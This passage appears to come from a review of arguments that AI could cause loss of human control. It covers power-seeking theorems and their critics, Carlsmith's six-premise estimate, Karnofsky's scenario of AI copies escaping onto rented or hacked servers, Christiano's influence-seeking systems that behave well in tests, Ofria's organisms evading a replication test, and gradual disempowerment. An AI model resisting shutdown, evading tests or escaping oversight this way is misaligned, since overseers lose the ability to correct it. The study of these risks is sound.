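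The randomness is a more serious weakness. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objected that developers don't choose goals at random, so the argument should consider which goals their choices will probably produce. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) develops the point with an example in which he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to shuffle his values into criminal ones, but doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal.

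If training gave 95% of agents a preference for shutting down whenever their operators asked, only 5% would have a reason to resist, however many other outcomes were available. Turner and colleagues had noted that some ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes might be more likely than others. The real percentage can't be worked out from their theorem, because their model doesn't include training.

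Thorstad also questions the counting of states. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has twelve states and there are three end states outside it, the best of the fifteen is in Dreamland 80% of the time. By the theorem's logic, most agents would go there voluntarily, and the danger would be easy to remove. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting 500 sheep and counting 501. But if that is right, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original result relied on that number too.

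This is a good objection to the percentages, but it is weaker against Omohundro's informal argument, which concerned an agent with a known goal. A robot whose goal is to play chess can't do so while it is switched off, no matter how many states a modeller includes.

### Some power or all of it

Even an agent with a reason to resist shutdown may not have a reason to take over the world. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove it. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

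- Some things, such as power, would help agents to achieve many different goals.
- Agents will probably pursue those things.
- They will probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim doesn't establish the second, and the second doesn't establish the third. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he knew he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which often seek power without trying to destroy every rival.

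The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to gather resources or improve its own mind.

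Gallow also tested the argument by assuming that an agent's desires are random. He found that rational agents would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or give them more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concluded that agents with random desires would have no better than even odds of making choices that promote their survival. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

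This can be reconciled with the theorem of Turner and colleagues, which it seems to contradict. In the example with four end states, an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer shutdown to any particular alternative as the reverse. It usually avoids shutdown because there are three alternatives, and at least one of them is probably better. The strength of the tendency therefore depends on what the agent could do if it stayed on. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, point out that Gallow's negative findings rest on random desires just as the positive ones do. They recommend that both sides study the goals AI systems are likely to have.

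Thorstad is optimistic about those goals. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. He expects systems trained on a wide range of material to be less likely to adopt crude goals than the simple game-playing agents in which researchers have found such goals.

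A chatbot's answer shows that it can recognise a bad plan, but this is weak evidence of what an agent built on the same model would do. Thorstad's earlier paper distinguishes understanding morality from being moved by it. His argument also has an odd implication for narrow systems. If broad training teaches a system why it should let people stop it, a narrow system might be more likely to have a motive to resist, if it could represent shutdown at all. The cooling program, for example, has no concept of an operator's authority.

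### What Tarsney's analysis rescues

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looked for what was right in the original idea. He represents a situation by all the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about from it. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it allows everything the other does, plus something else. Tarsney proved that, between two such situations, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the one that gives it more power.

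Survival usually qualifies, because an agent that is off can only do nothing, while one that is running can do nothing or do something else. This comparison doesn't depend on how many states a modeller draws, so it avoids part of the Dreamland problem. But it assumes that doing nothing while running has the same consequences as being off. That assumption fails for an agent that values obedience, because staying on and doing nothing would still disobey an instruction to shut down.

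Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that in such cases no general ranking of options by power can predict what agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes will take the first option, because it always succeeds, while the second succeeds 5/6 of the time. An agent that is happy with only one outcome will take the second, because it succeeds half the time, while the first succeeds a third of the time. Which option gives the agent more power therefore depends on its goal.

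The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already expected to do well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. He thinks the general argument may predict little in a world where even the strongest agents can't hope for such power. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals or that aligning them will be hard. He also doesn't assume that one agent's gain in power is always another's loss, though it clearly is when an agent disables its off switch, because its operator can no longer use it.

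Thorstad and Gallow have therefore shown that the models don't establish a general drive to dominate. But they haven't refuted the more limited claim that an agent has some reason to resist shutdown if shutdown would interrupt something it is trying to achieve, it can represent and affect that shutdown, and it doesn't care more about complying. A fairly narrow system could meet these conditions.

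An agent can have some reason to resist shutdown and still do better by complying. Suppose its goal is worth 0.9 if it successfully resists, 0.6 if it accepts shutdown and people finish most of the work themselves, and 0 if it tries to resist and fails. It should resist only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. A narrow agent that understood its position would often have good reason to comply, because people could respond in ways it couldn't handle and its odds would be worse than that. The cooling program wouldn't make this calculation. It would keep cooling the sensors because that had worked before, even if it had no chance against operators who noticed.

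## Arguments from power instead of general intelligence (from 2018)

In Bostrom's argument, an AI has a good chance of successfully resisting shutdown because it is superintelligent. From 2018, several writers argued that a catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence. They described the dangerous system by the harm it could cause, such as millions of deaths or the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and left open what else it could do. A critic can't answer this version just by showing that superintelligence is far off. But any system with that much power might have to be generally intelligent, in which case the argument would still depend on general intelligence.

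### A few crucial capabilities

People worry about superintelligence because, by assumption, it would have whatever abilities a takeover requires. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), a post for the Foundational Research Institute, Kaj Sotala considered an AI that had only those abilities, which he called crucial capabilities. People watching only for superintelligence might miss such a system. Among these capabilities, Sotala focused on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and assumed there were others.

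The post replaces superintelligence with a "dumb" AGI, which is still fairly general. The abstract of the full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, makes the broader claim that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term "narrow AI" and superintelligence.

How good an AI has to be at biological warfare depends on how good everyone else is at defending against it. In some positions, an AI would need no unusual ability. Sotala pointed out that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if they were authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal.

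Sotala also argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe without having a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that destroyed civilisation and itself in the same attack would not have one, because it would not dominate anything afterwards. He therefore defined a lower threshold, a *major* strategic advantage, as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning serious damage to human well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths.

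If there are several AIs, some might act long before they are ready. For example, an AI might have a 5% chance of success if it acts now. Another year's preparation would raise that to 20%, but a rival has an 80% chance of moving first and ruining its plans. Waiting therefore gives it a 4% chance overall, so it should act now, even though it will almost certainly fail. In a scenario that Sotala called "the wars of the desperate AIs", many fairly weak systems reason like this, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

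These systems need less generality because they don't have to withstand a long human response. People regain control, but only after a disaster. Sotala thought the resulting turmoil could also make a worse failure more likely, because institutions would find it harder to coordinate and plan.

An AI might not need to escape, because its makers might release it deliberately. Sotala listed possible reasons, including competition, crime, ethical beliefs, confidence in its safety and desperation, for instance if they were close to death. An AI could even be in charge while officially confined, without being good at hacking. If a company's AI adviser had never been wrong, managers might not want to risk their jobs by ignoring it.

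### Prepotent AI

The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger wanted a description of dangerous AI that would stay useful however the technology developed. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, called an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that met two conditions:

- *Impact.* The change would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
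- *Unstoppability.* No group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should.

Under the second condition, if people could switch off a set of AI systems but never do because each country fears falling behind the others, those systems aren't prepotent. Critch and Krueger mentioned a case like this, in which AI leads humanity to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point, but they mostly set it aside.

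They wrote that AI could cause extinction "without ever achieving human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning capabilities". They also avoided assuming that it would be an agent. By "AI system" they meant any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. They suggested three capabilities that might make a system prepotent:

- *Technological autonomy*: doing original research and engineering better than the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals.
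- *Replication speed*: making copies of itself and using up physical resources too quickly for people to intervene.
- *Social acumen*: manipulating countries into giving up control of their resources.

Technological autonomy is a demanding requirement. A system that could out-research all the world's scientists would be close to superintelligent by most standards, even if it lacked unrelated abilities. Replication, however, may require no general intelligence. Critch and Krueger compared it to the way a virus destroys a large animal by taking its cells apart to make more viruses. The virus is not more intelligent than the animal and only has to get past its immune system, which they called "a domain-specific problem".

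The virus shows that something can be unstoppable without being intelligent, but it is less clear that anything similar could happen to humanity as a whole. People could study a runaway replicator, cut off its supplies and design something to attack it, so it would have to spread too fast for these defenses to work. No existing machine can build copies of itself from raw materials. Software copies itself easily, but only on computers that people own and supply with power.

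Critch and Krueger illustrated the power of social acumen with the Holocaust, which they attributed in large part to Hitler's influential use of language at a time of political unrest. The example shows how much harm persuasion can do, but it does not show that a system good only at persuasion could do the same. Hitler also had a party, a police force and an army, and the general intelligence to use them.

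Prepotent AI wouldn't necessarily be harmful, but Critch and Krueger thought that without great care it probably would be. They compared an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, where a person would almost certainly die, because people can live only within a narrow range of temperatures and air pressures, and need oxygen, water and complicated food. Machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. The comparison is weakened, like the theorems about agents with random goals, because developers don't choose at random. Critch and Krueger accepted that the odds would depend on how much effort people put into constraining AI.

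### Why breadth might come first

Even if a narrow system could be dangerous, developers may build a general one sooner. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) distinguished two ways to make AI good at many things. Developers can optimise a system separately for each task, much as people had to design separate machines to use electricity. Or they can build a system that learns new tasks with little or no task-specific training, by generalising from experience.

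Training for a single task works best with plenty of examples or quick feedback. A chess program can play a huge number of practice games against itself, but nobody can let an AI run a million companies for ten years each to learn which decisions lead to bankruptcy. Political strategy and much scientific research have the same problem. Ngo therefore expected an AI to become a good chief executive by learning other things first and generalising from them. If he was right, the first systems able to cause loss of control would probably be general, even if loss of control might not strictly require generality.

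The argument is weaker for skills that a computer can test. A program can check within seconds whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so developers could train an AI specifically for hacking, much as they did for chess. Training one specifically for biological warfare would be harder, because experiments with living things are slow. Some of Sotala's crucial capabilities are therefore more likely than others to depend on broad training.

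Ngo's distinction is also a matter of degree. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* includes a discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky of whether the language model GPT-3 merely memorised patterns. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, because a system that memorises more and more of them eventually has to start understanding them. Yudkowsky found it plausible that an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, before the world ended. He was much less comfortable with the idea of an AI designing microscopic machines that proteins could help to build. He considered this a different order of problem, and thought it no coincidence that it was also the only one of the two that offered a way to change the world. If he was right, the abilities that confer the most power are also among the hardest to acquire, so superhuman ability in mathematics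 may be a poor guide to how close AI is to acquiring them.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Joseph Carlsmith combined several of these ideas in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, confer significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.
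- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Its model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings. It could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

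AlphaGo makes plans, but its model of the world contains only a Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model might contain a great deal of information about power and still lack strategic awareness if it doesn't use that information to make plans.

The properties can belong to a group of systems even if no member has them all. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a company replaces its chief executive with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts how much money each plan will make, and a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider it legal and ethical. Together the programs pursue the company's earnings, although none does so alone.

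Carlsmith wrote that the threat didn't require AGI or superintelligence. He thought specialised systems would often be safer. An AI that excelled at one kind of medical research but was bad at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy might be just as useful for curing cancer as a more general system, and much less dangerous. But he thought some specialised systems could be "very dangerous" if they had strategic awareness. One might break into computers and copy itself widely, while another might design a virus or swing an election. Partly for this reason, he chose advanced capability as the threshold.

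Carlsmith disagreed with Critch and Krueger about whether the danger depends on agency. Radioactive contamination from a damaged reactor may be hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. He thought an AI that didn't seek power could do great harm with the power it already had, but people would probably contain it because it wouldn't resist them. He admitted that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison, since they replicate, but said they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

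One of Carlsmith's own examples shows that a system can defeat a safety measure without planning or strategic awareness. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. Ofria then varied the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

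These organisms did not understand that anyone was testing them. Mutation produced many variants, and the ones that got past the test survived. That was enough to beat one fixed test and an improved version of it, but Ofria could still have ended the experiment by turning off the computer.

### Six premises and a probability

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all six are true.

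| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some will seek power in ways that do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion in total. | 65% | 13.5% |
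| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his total of about 5% highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Fairly small changes to the probabilities of his premises can nearly double the total. If premise 1 were 80% and premises 3 and 5 were each 50%, the total would be 9.9%.

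In support of premise 2, he argued that planning and strategic awareness help with many tasks that people want done. But he warned that predictions of the form "humans use this ability for this task, so AI will need it too" have a poor record. One of his examples for premise 3 was an experiment in which simulated creatures could hide from predators in trees. They evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them.

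His 40% for premise 5 means he thought people were more likely than not to avoid permanent disempowerment, even after $1 trillion of damage. They could recall products, pass laws or ban some uses of AI. An AI might outperform the best individual workers and still lose to large organisations with AI of their own. Carlsmith also did not assume a sudden jump in abilities or a single AI that dominates the world. He pointed out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no one person rules the Earth.

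The total covers only one kind of catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive, because the catastrophe happens only if every premise is true. Sotala's approach is disjunctive, because any one of several routes is enough. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe. Real routes would share causes, such as careless developers, so adding a route may raise the combined chance by less than it would if the routes were independent.

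#### If the argument required full generality

Premise 1 would change most directly, because a system that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people is harder to build than one that excels at a few powerful tasks. If the estimate for premise 1 fell from 65% to 45% and the others stayed the same, the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.6%.

But the other estimates should change, because they would now describe more capable systems. Carlsmith warned that his definition included some systems that might not be very threatening. Excluding those would make premise 5 more likely, since fully general systems would be harder to stop. If the estimate for premise 5 rose from 40% to 55%, the total would be 4.9%, almost the same as before. Premise 2 might also change, because companies may have less reason to build a fully general system than a set of specialised ones.

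Requiring full generality can't raise Carlsmith's total if all the estimates are consistent, because the total already includes every catastrophe caused by fully general systems that plan and have strategic awareness. It lowers the total by the share of the risk that comes from less general systems. Someone who thinks that only full AGI could defeat humanity should therefore accept nearly the same total with or without the requirement. Lowering only the estimate for premise 1 counts the same doubt twice, since part of the reason for a low estimate of premise 5 was that some of the systems would be too weak.

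### Winning by number

Karnofsky dropped the assumption that a dangerous AI would be more capable than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined an AI that could do roughly anything a person working remotely from a computer could, and asked how many copies its makers could run.

His answer depends on the difference between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. He measured both in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and based his figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy:

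10^30 FLOP for training ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second for each copy = 10^16 seconds

That is about 300 million years of running time, so the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year each. If training took a year, the same computers could run all the copies at once. Karnofsky noted that 300 million was more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

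The figures are rough. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and that running each copy would take about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her central estimate, with the same computing power for training, would give 30 million copies. He expected the number to be larger if human-level AI arrived later, because developers would have used more computing power to train it.

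More recently, Amodei estimated in *The Adolescence of Technology* that developers could use the resources that trained a powerful AI to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the expected size of computing clusters around 2027. A million such copies could do as much work as 10 to 100 million people, except where they had to wait for the physical world or other software.

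Karnofsky assumed, rather than argued, that AIs would coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asked whether they could succeed. The obvious countermeasure would be to shut down the data centres, so he thought the AIs would first need a place where people couldn't easily do this. They might pay or threaten people to rent servers for them, appear to do a company's work while using its computers for their own plans, or make a deal with a government. Even if humanity restricted AI to a few copies, one that escaped could multiply on hacked or rented machines.

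*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a non-specialist's reply, found the conclusion plausible but doubted that it depended on so many copies. The number of copies affects how much work the AIs could do and how hard they would be to find. But if they didn't coordinate, even 300 million copies would not amount to one powerful opponent.

Under this argument, a system doesn't need superhuman ability in any particular domain, but it still needs a wide range of abilities. Copying a system adds no new kinds of ability, so 300 million copies of a chess engine still couldn't rent a server. A general system can fill every role in a takeover with copies of itself. Specialised systems could perhaps fill those roles between them, but something would have to coordinate their work.

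### Power defined by its result

In *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung describes the dangerous system only by its result, the disempowerment of humanity. He argues that it will be possible by 2100 to build AI capable of this, and that if it is possible, somebody will build it. He also argues that some of this AI will be misaligned and will try to disempower humanity, because doing so would help it achieve many different goals. He concludes that if AI is able to disempower humanity and tries to, it will succeed.

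Dung's argument has no equivalent of Carlsmith's fifth premise, since the systems he describes are by definition able to win against people who try to stop them. The question of whether people could stop them is instead part of his first premise. Recent progress in AI is good evidence that systems will become more capable, but weaker evidence that they will become capable enough to overcome all human opposition.

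In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen and colleagues start from the claims that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then consider four ways in which one of these claims could turn out to be false:

- *Technical plateau.* Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau.* People ban the research that would make it so.
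- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight.* People can reliably detect and disable the AIs that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each had a 50% chance of failing, given that the previous ones had failed, the probability of destruction would be about 6%. In a commentary on the paper, Dung objected that humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list, such as well-behaved AIs holding the others in check, so the method gives only an upper limit. Cappelen and colleagues were happy to add this as a fifth story and agreed that their figure was an upper limit, but they doubted that it was much too high. Similarly, someone who estimates the chance that a friend will miss a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered most of the likely reasons.

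Their definition of a technical plateau matters for the question of generality. They considered a case in which relatively weak AIs cause human extinction over hundreds of years, and said this would not count as a plateau because the AIs had turned out to be powerful enough to cause extinction. To show that AI will plateau in this sense, someone who argues that AGI is impossible would therefore also have to show that nothing short of AGI could cause extinction, even over a very long time.

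The definition also has a drawback. Researchers can measure whether a model writes better code than last year's, but no such test can show whether it could eventually cause extinction. They would need a theory of how it might do so, including which abilities it would use.

### Whether enough power requires generality

A common objection is that these arguments leave general intelligence out of the definition but still depend on it. An AI that outperformed the best humans at politics, and overcame everyone who tried to stop it, would have to understand language, people, institutions and technology. It would be odd to say that such a system wasn't generally intelligent.

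Carlsmith's argument gives this objection some support. Strategic awareness requires a broad and accurate model of the world, and several of the tasks on his list combine different skills. Planning a military campaign, for example, requires thinking about supplies, weather, morale and what the enemy believes. Carlsmith also preferred a stricter threshold, at which machines could do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, though he didn't think the danger depended on reaching it. In a footnote, he allowed that the general case for caution about building agents much more intelligent than people might require automating human abilities more fully than his definition did.

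*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises and adds, as a precondition, a more limited kind of knowledge called situational awareness. Some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This might help a system behave well during tests and differently afterwards. But a system that wanted to stay out of control would probably also need to know things like how to move money or find a lawyer, which situational awareness does not include.

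The objection is right that most of these arguments require breadth, and probably also the ability to learn, but an AI could have both without matching humans in every area. It could be superb at hacking and competent at planning and bargaining, yet fall short of AGI because it was worse than a child at judging whether a stack of boxes will fall over. That might not affect its chances of taking over a computer network, though another weakness might.

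The objection is weaker when people give an AI its power, as in Wiener's example of a machine that launches missiles. Generality matters more if the system has to gain and keep power against opposition, which a permanent loss of control usually requires. Critch and Krueger's fast replicator might be an exception, if it is possible to build one.

These arguments also imply that tests of an AI model can't show by themselves whether it is powerful enough to be dangerous. A model with the same hacking skills might be harmless against a well-defended electricity grid but disastrous against a neglected one. The same model could also become more dangerous if a company gave it a larger budget, or less dangerous if engineers repaired the software it would have attacked.

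## Losing control slowly by handing over decisions (from 2019)

In Carlsmith's and Karnofsky's arguments, AI systems have to defeat people who try to stop them. From 2019, several writers described how people could lose control without a fight, by handing over one decision after another to faster or cheaper machines. This is mostly passive loss of control. No AI has to seek power, and no single AI has to be generally intelligent, but people may still be unable to take the decisions back.

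### Getting what is easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways this could go wrong. The first arises because machine learning improves by trial and error, which requires a quick way to tell success from failure. A system can try thousands of messages to find the ones that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but trial and error can't quickly show whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. More powerful AI therefore widens the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't.

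Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. The police ask an AI system to reduce the number of reports. Better patrols would prevent a tenth of the burglaries, leaving 540 reports. A longer reporting form would prevent none, but if only 45% of victims completed it, there would be 450 reports. A system whose only goal is to reduce reports will recommend the longer form.

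People can notice a trick like this and change the measure, and Christiano expected that to work for a while. But as companies and governments became too complicated for anyone to follow, people would need AI to find the faults in their measures, and would have to judge that AI by another measure. Investors would own shares in very profitable companies, while their advisers misled them into thinking their money was having an effect. Christiano thought people might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a time. Any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

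In the second scenario, some systems seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would have a reason to perform well, both in tests and at work, because doing so would earn it more responsibility. Such systems could be useful for years. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might leave society too weak to recover from a mass failure of its automation, and the systems would have less to gain from cooperating. A few would stop doing their jobs. The disruption would put others in situations unlike any in their training, and the failures would spread. Christiano also described a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order that is not carried out.

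This ending is an active loss of control, much like Bostrom's treacherous turn but involving many systems. It requires more generality than the first scenario. The police software only has to predict how many people will finish a form, while an influence-seeking system has to model its own situation well enough to detect when cooperation no longer helps it gain influence. These systems still need less ability than Bostrom's, because people have already put them in charge of important things.

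### Companies that no one can stop

In their 2020 paper, Critch and Krueger had mostly set aside cases in which people could stop AI but never do. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, took them up with a story about a "production web":

1. Companies buy software that recommends management decisions, and managers find that it can run their staff directly.
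2. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so nearly all of them do.
3. Automated companies in mining, construction, property and power trade with each other until they no longer need anything from outside the group.
4. They sell people a great many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing any harm. Regulators can't follow their accounts.
5. People eventually agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then everyone depends on them for basic needs, and their facilities are too well defended to shut down.
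6. The companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch told several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate as well. He called such a process *robust* because it continues even if someone interferes with one participant, and *agent-agnostic* because it doesn't matter who carries out which step. For example, if one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the rest keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. In the same way, closing one company or fixing its AI would not stop the production web, because a competitor would take its place. Critch thought people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

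It's unclear whether the story is mainly about competition or misaligned AI. The software keeps each company's directors fairly content while doing something that will eventually kill them, which most people would call misaligned. An adviser that truly served the directors would presumably warn them. Competition matters if the warning wouldn't be enough to make them stop, because any company that stopped alone would go out of business.

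Another of Critch's stories, a "flash war", requires a much less capable AI. Two hostile countries each connect an attack detector to weapons set for all-out retaliation. One detector malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people decide whether to fire, but the detector gives them false information and the result is the same. Like Wiener's missile machine, the detector can be very narrow.

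### Why institutions have needed people

People lose their influence over the production web because the companies stop needing them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended this argument to economies, cultures and states. They think all three serve people fairly well now for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they fail if they don't meet people's basic needs. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken, even if nobody intends it and every AI does what its user asks.

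#### The economy

Payments for labour make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies sell coffee to people because people have money, which most of them get by working. Employers have reason to replace a worker with an AI system that can do the same job, because the system works around the clock, a second copy needs only computing power, and no minimum wage or social security contributions apply. Once a job seems likely to disappear, people stop training for it, which makes it harder to go back to human workers.

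Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than before, but they control a shrinking share of an economy that mostly serves the needs of machines. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't afford necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, a landowner who could earn ten times as much from a data centre as from growing wheat will probably stop growing wheat.

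Wages might mislead people about when this would happen. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People initially become more valuable at the tasks machines can't do, but then those tasks run out.

#### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. Some harmful ones have lasted a long time, but those that did the most damage tended to die out with the communities that held them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit will disappear if AI systems can create ideas, choose between them and pass them on to one another. People might also spend more time with AI companions, which can offer endless patience and affection.

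Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and these became part of the training data for later models. People could then get other companies' models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of text. Sydney spread because people found it interesting, so it is weak evidence for a culture that no longer depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues accept that it did little harm.

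The cultural part of the argument is also the hardest to test, because culture shapes what people want. If AI systems influenced people's wishes and then satisfied them, surveys might show that everyone was happy with the arrangement. Chin and colleagues would still count this as some loss of control.

#### The state

Governments rely on their citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and generally obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reliance has given even autocrats a reason to provide schools and some legal rights. They compare a future state funded by AI to a *rentier state*, one that lives on income such as oil revenue. Such states can often buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and give less attention to everyone else.

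### A state that no longer depends on taxing wages

Suppose a country taxes all income at 30%, and wages make up 60% of its income. AI then quadruples the country's income but cuts wages to 3% of the new total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 120 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 36 |
| Tax on profits and other income | 120 | 1,164 |
| Total revenue | 300 | 1,200 |
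| Revenue lost if wages fall by a tenth | 18 (6%) | 3.6 (0.3%) |

Before automation, the government has a financial reason to look after its workers. A school programme that costs 10 a year and eventually raises wages by a tenth brings in another 18 in tax. After automation, the same programme brings in only 3.6. A strike that would have cost the government 6% of its revenue before automation now costs it 0.3%, and hardly affects the companies that pay the rest.

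The government could easily make up for the lost wages. If it gave a third of its revenue to the public, people would have 484 in total, with 400 from payments and 84 from wages after tax, compared with 420 before. They would be about 15% better off, but more than four-fifths of their income would depend on the government's decision to keep paying.

If a later government cut the payments, people could protest. Rulers facing protests have always needed police and soldiers, who come from the same population and may refuse orders. If surveillance software and armed drones did most of their work, fewer people could refuse. Citizens could still vote, but officials would have less to fear from ignoring the result.

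The comparison with oil states supports this only as a tendency. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in the 1960s, and it still is one. But it taxes wages and needs workers, so it doesn't show what happens when a government needs neither wage taxes nor workers.

People might also still control the government in this example. Most people would then have lost power to a small group of people, which is bad but isn't loss of control in the Safety Report's sense. It would become loss of control if the ministers couldn't direct the system either, for example because AI drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised on whether to change them, and nobody could follow its reasoning.

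### How one loss leads to another

These institutions can keep each other in check, since governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on each other can also work against people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same on a larger scale. If they succeeded, they would have more money to spend on influence, and the government would collect more of its revenue from them.

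Attempts to fix one institution can also make more depend on another. The payments in the example above solve an economic problem by making people dependent on the state. Letting the state protect people from manipulative AI would give it power over what they read and hear. More direct democracy would give people more power over the state but also make the state more vulnerable to whatever shapes their opinions.

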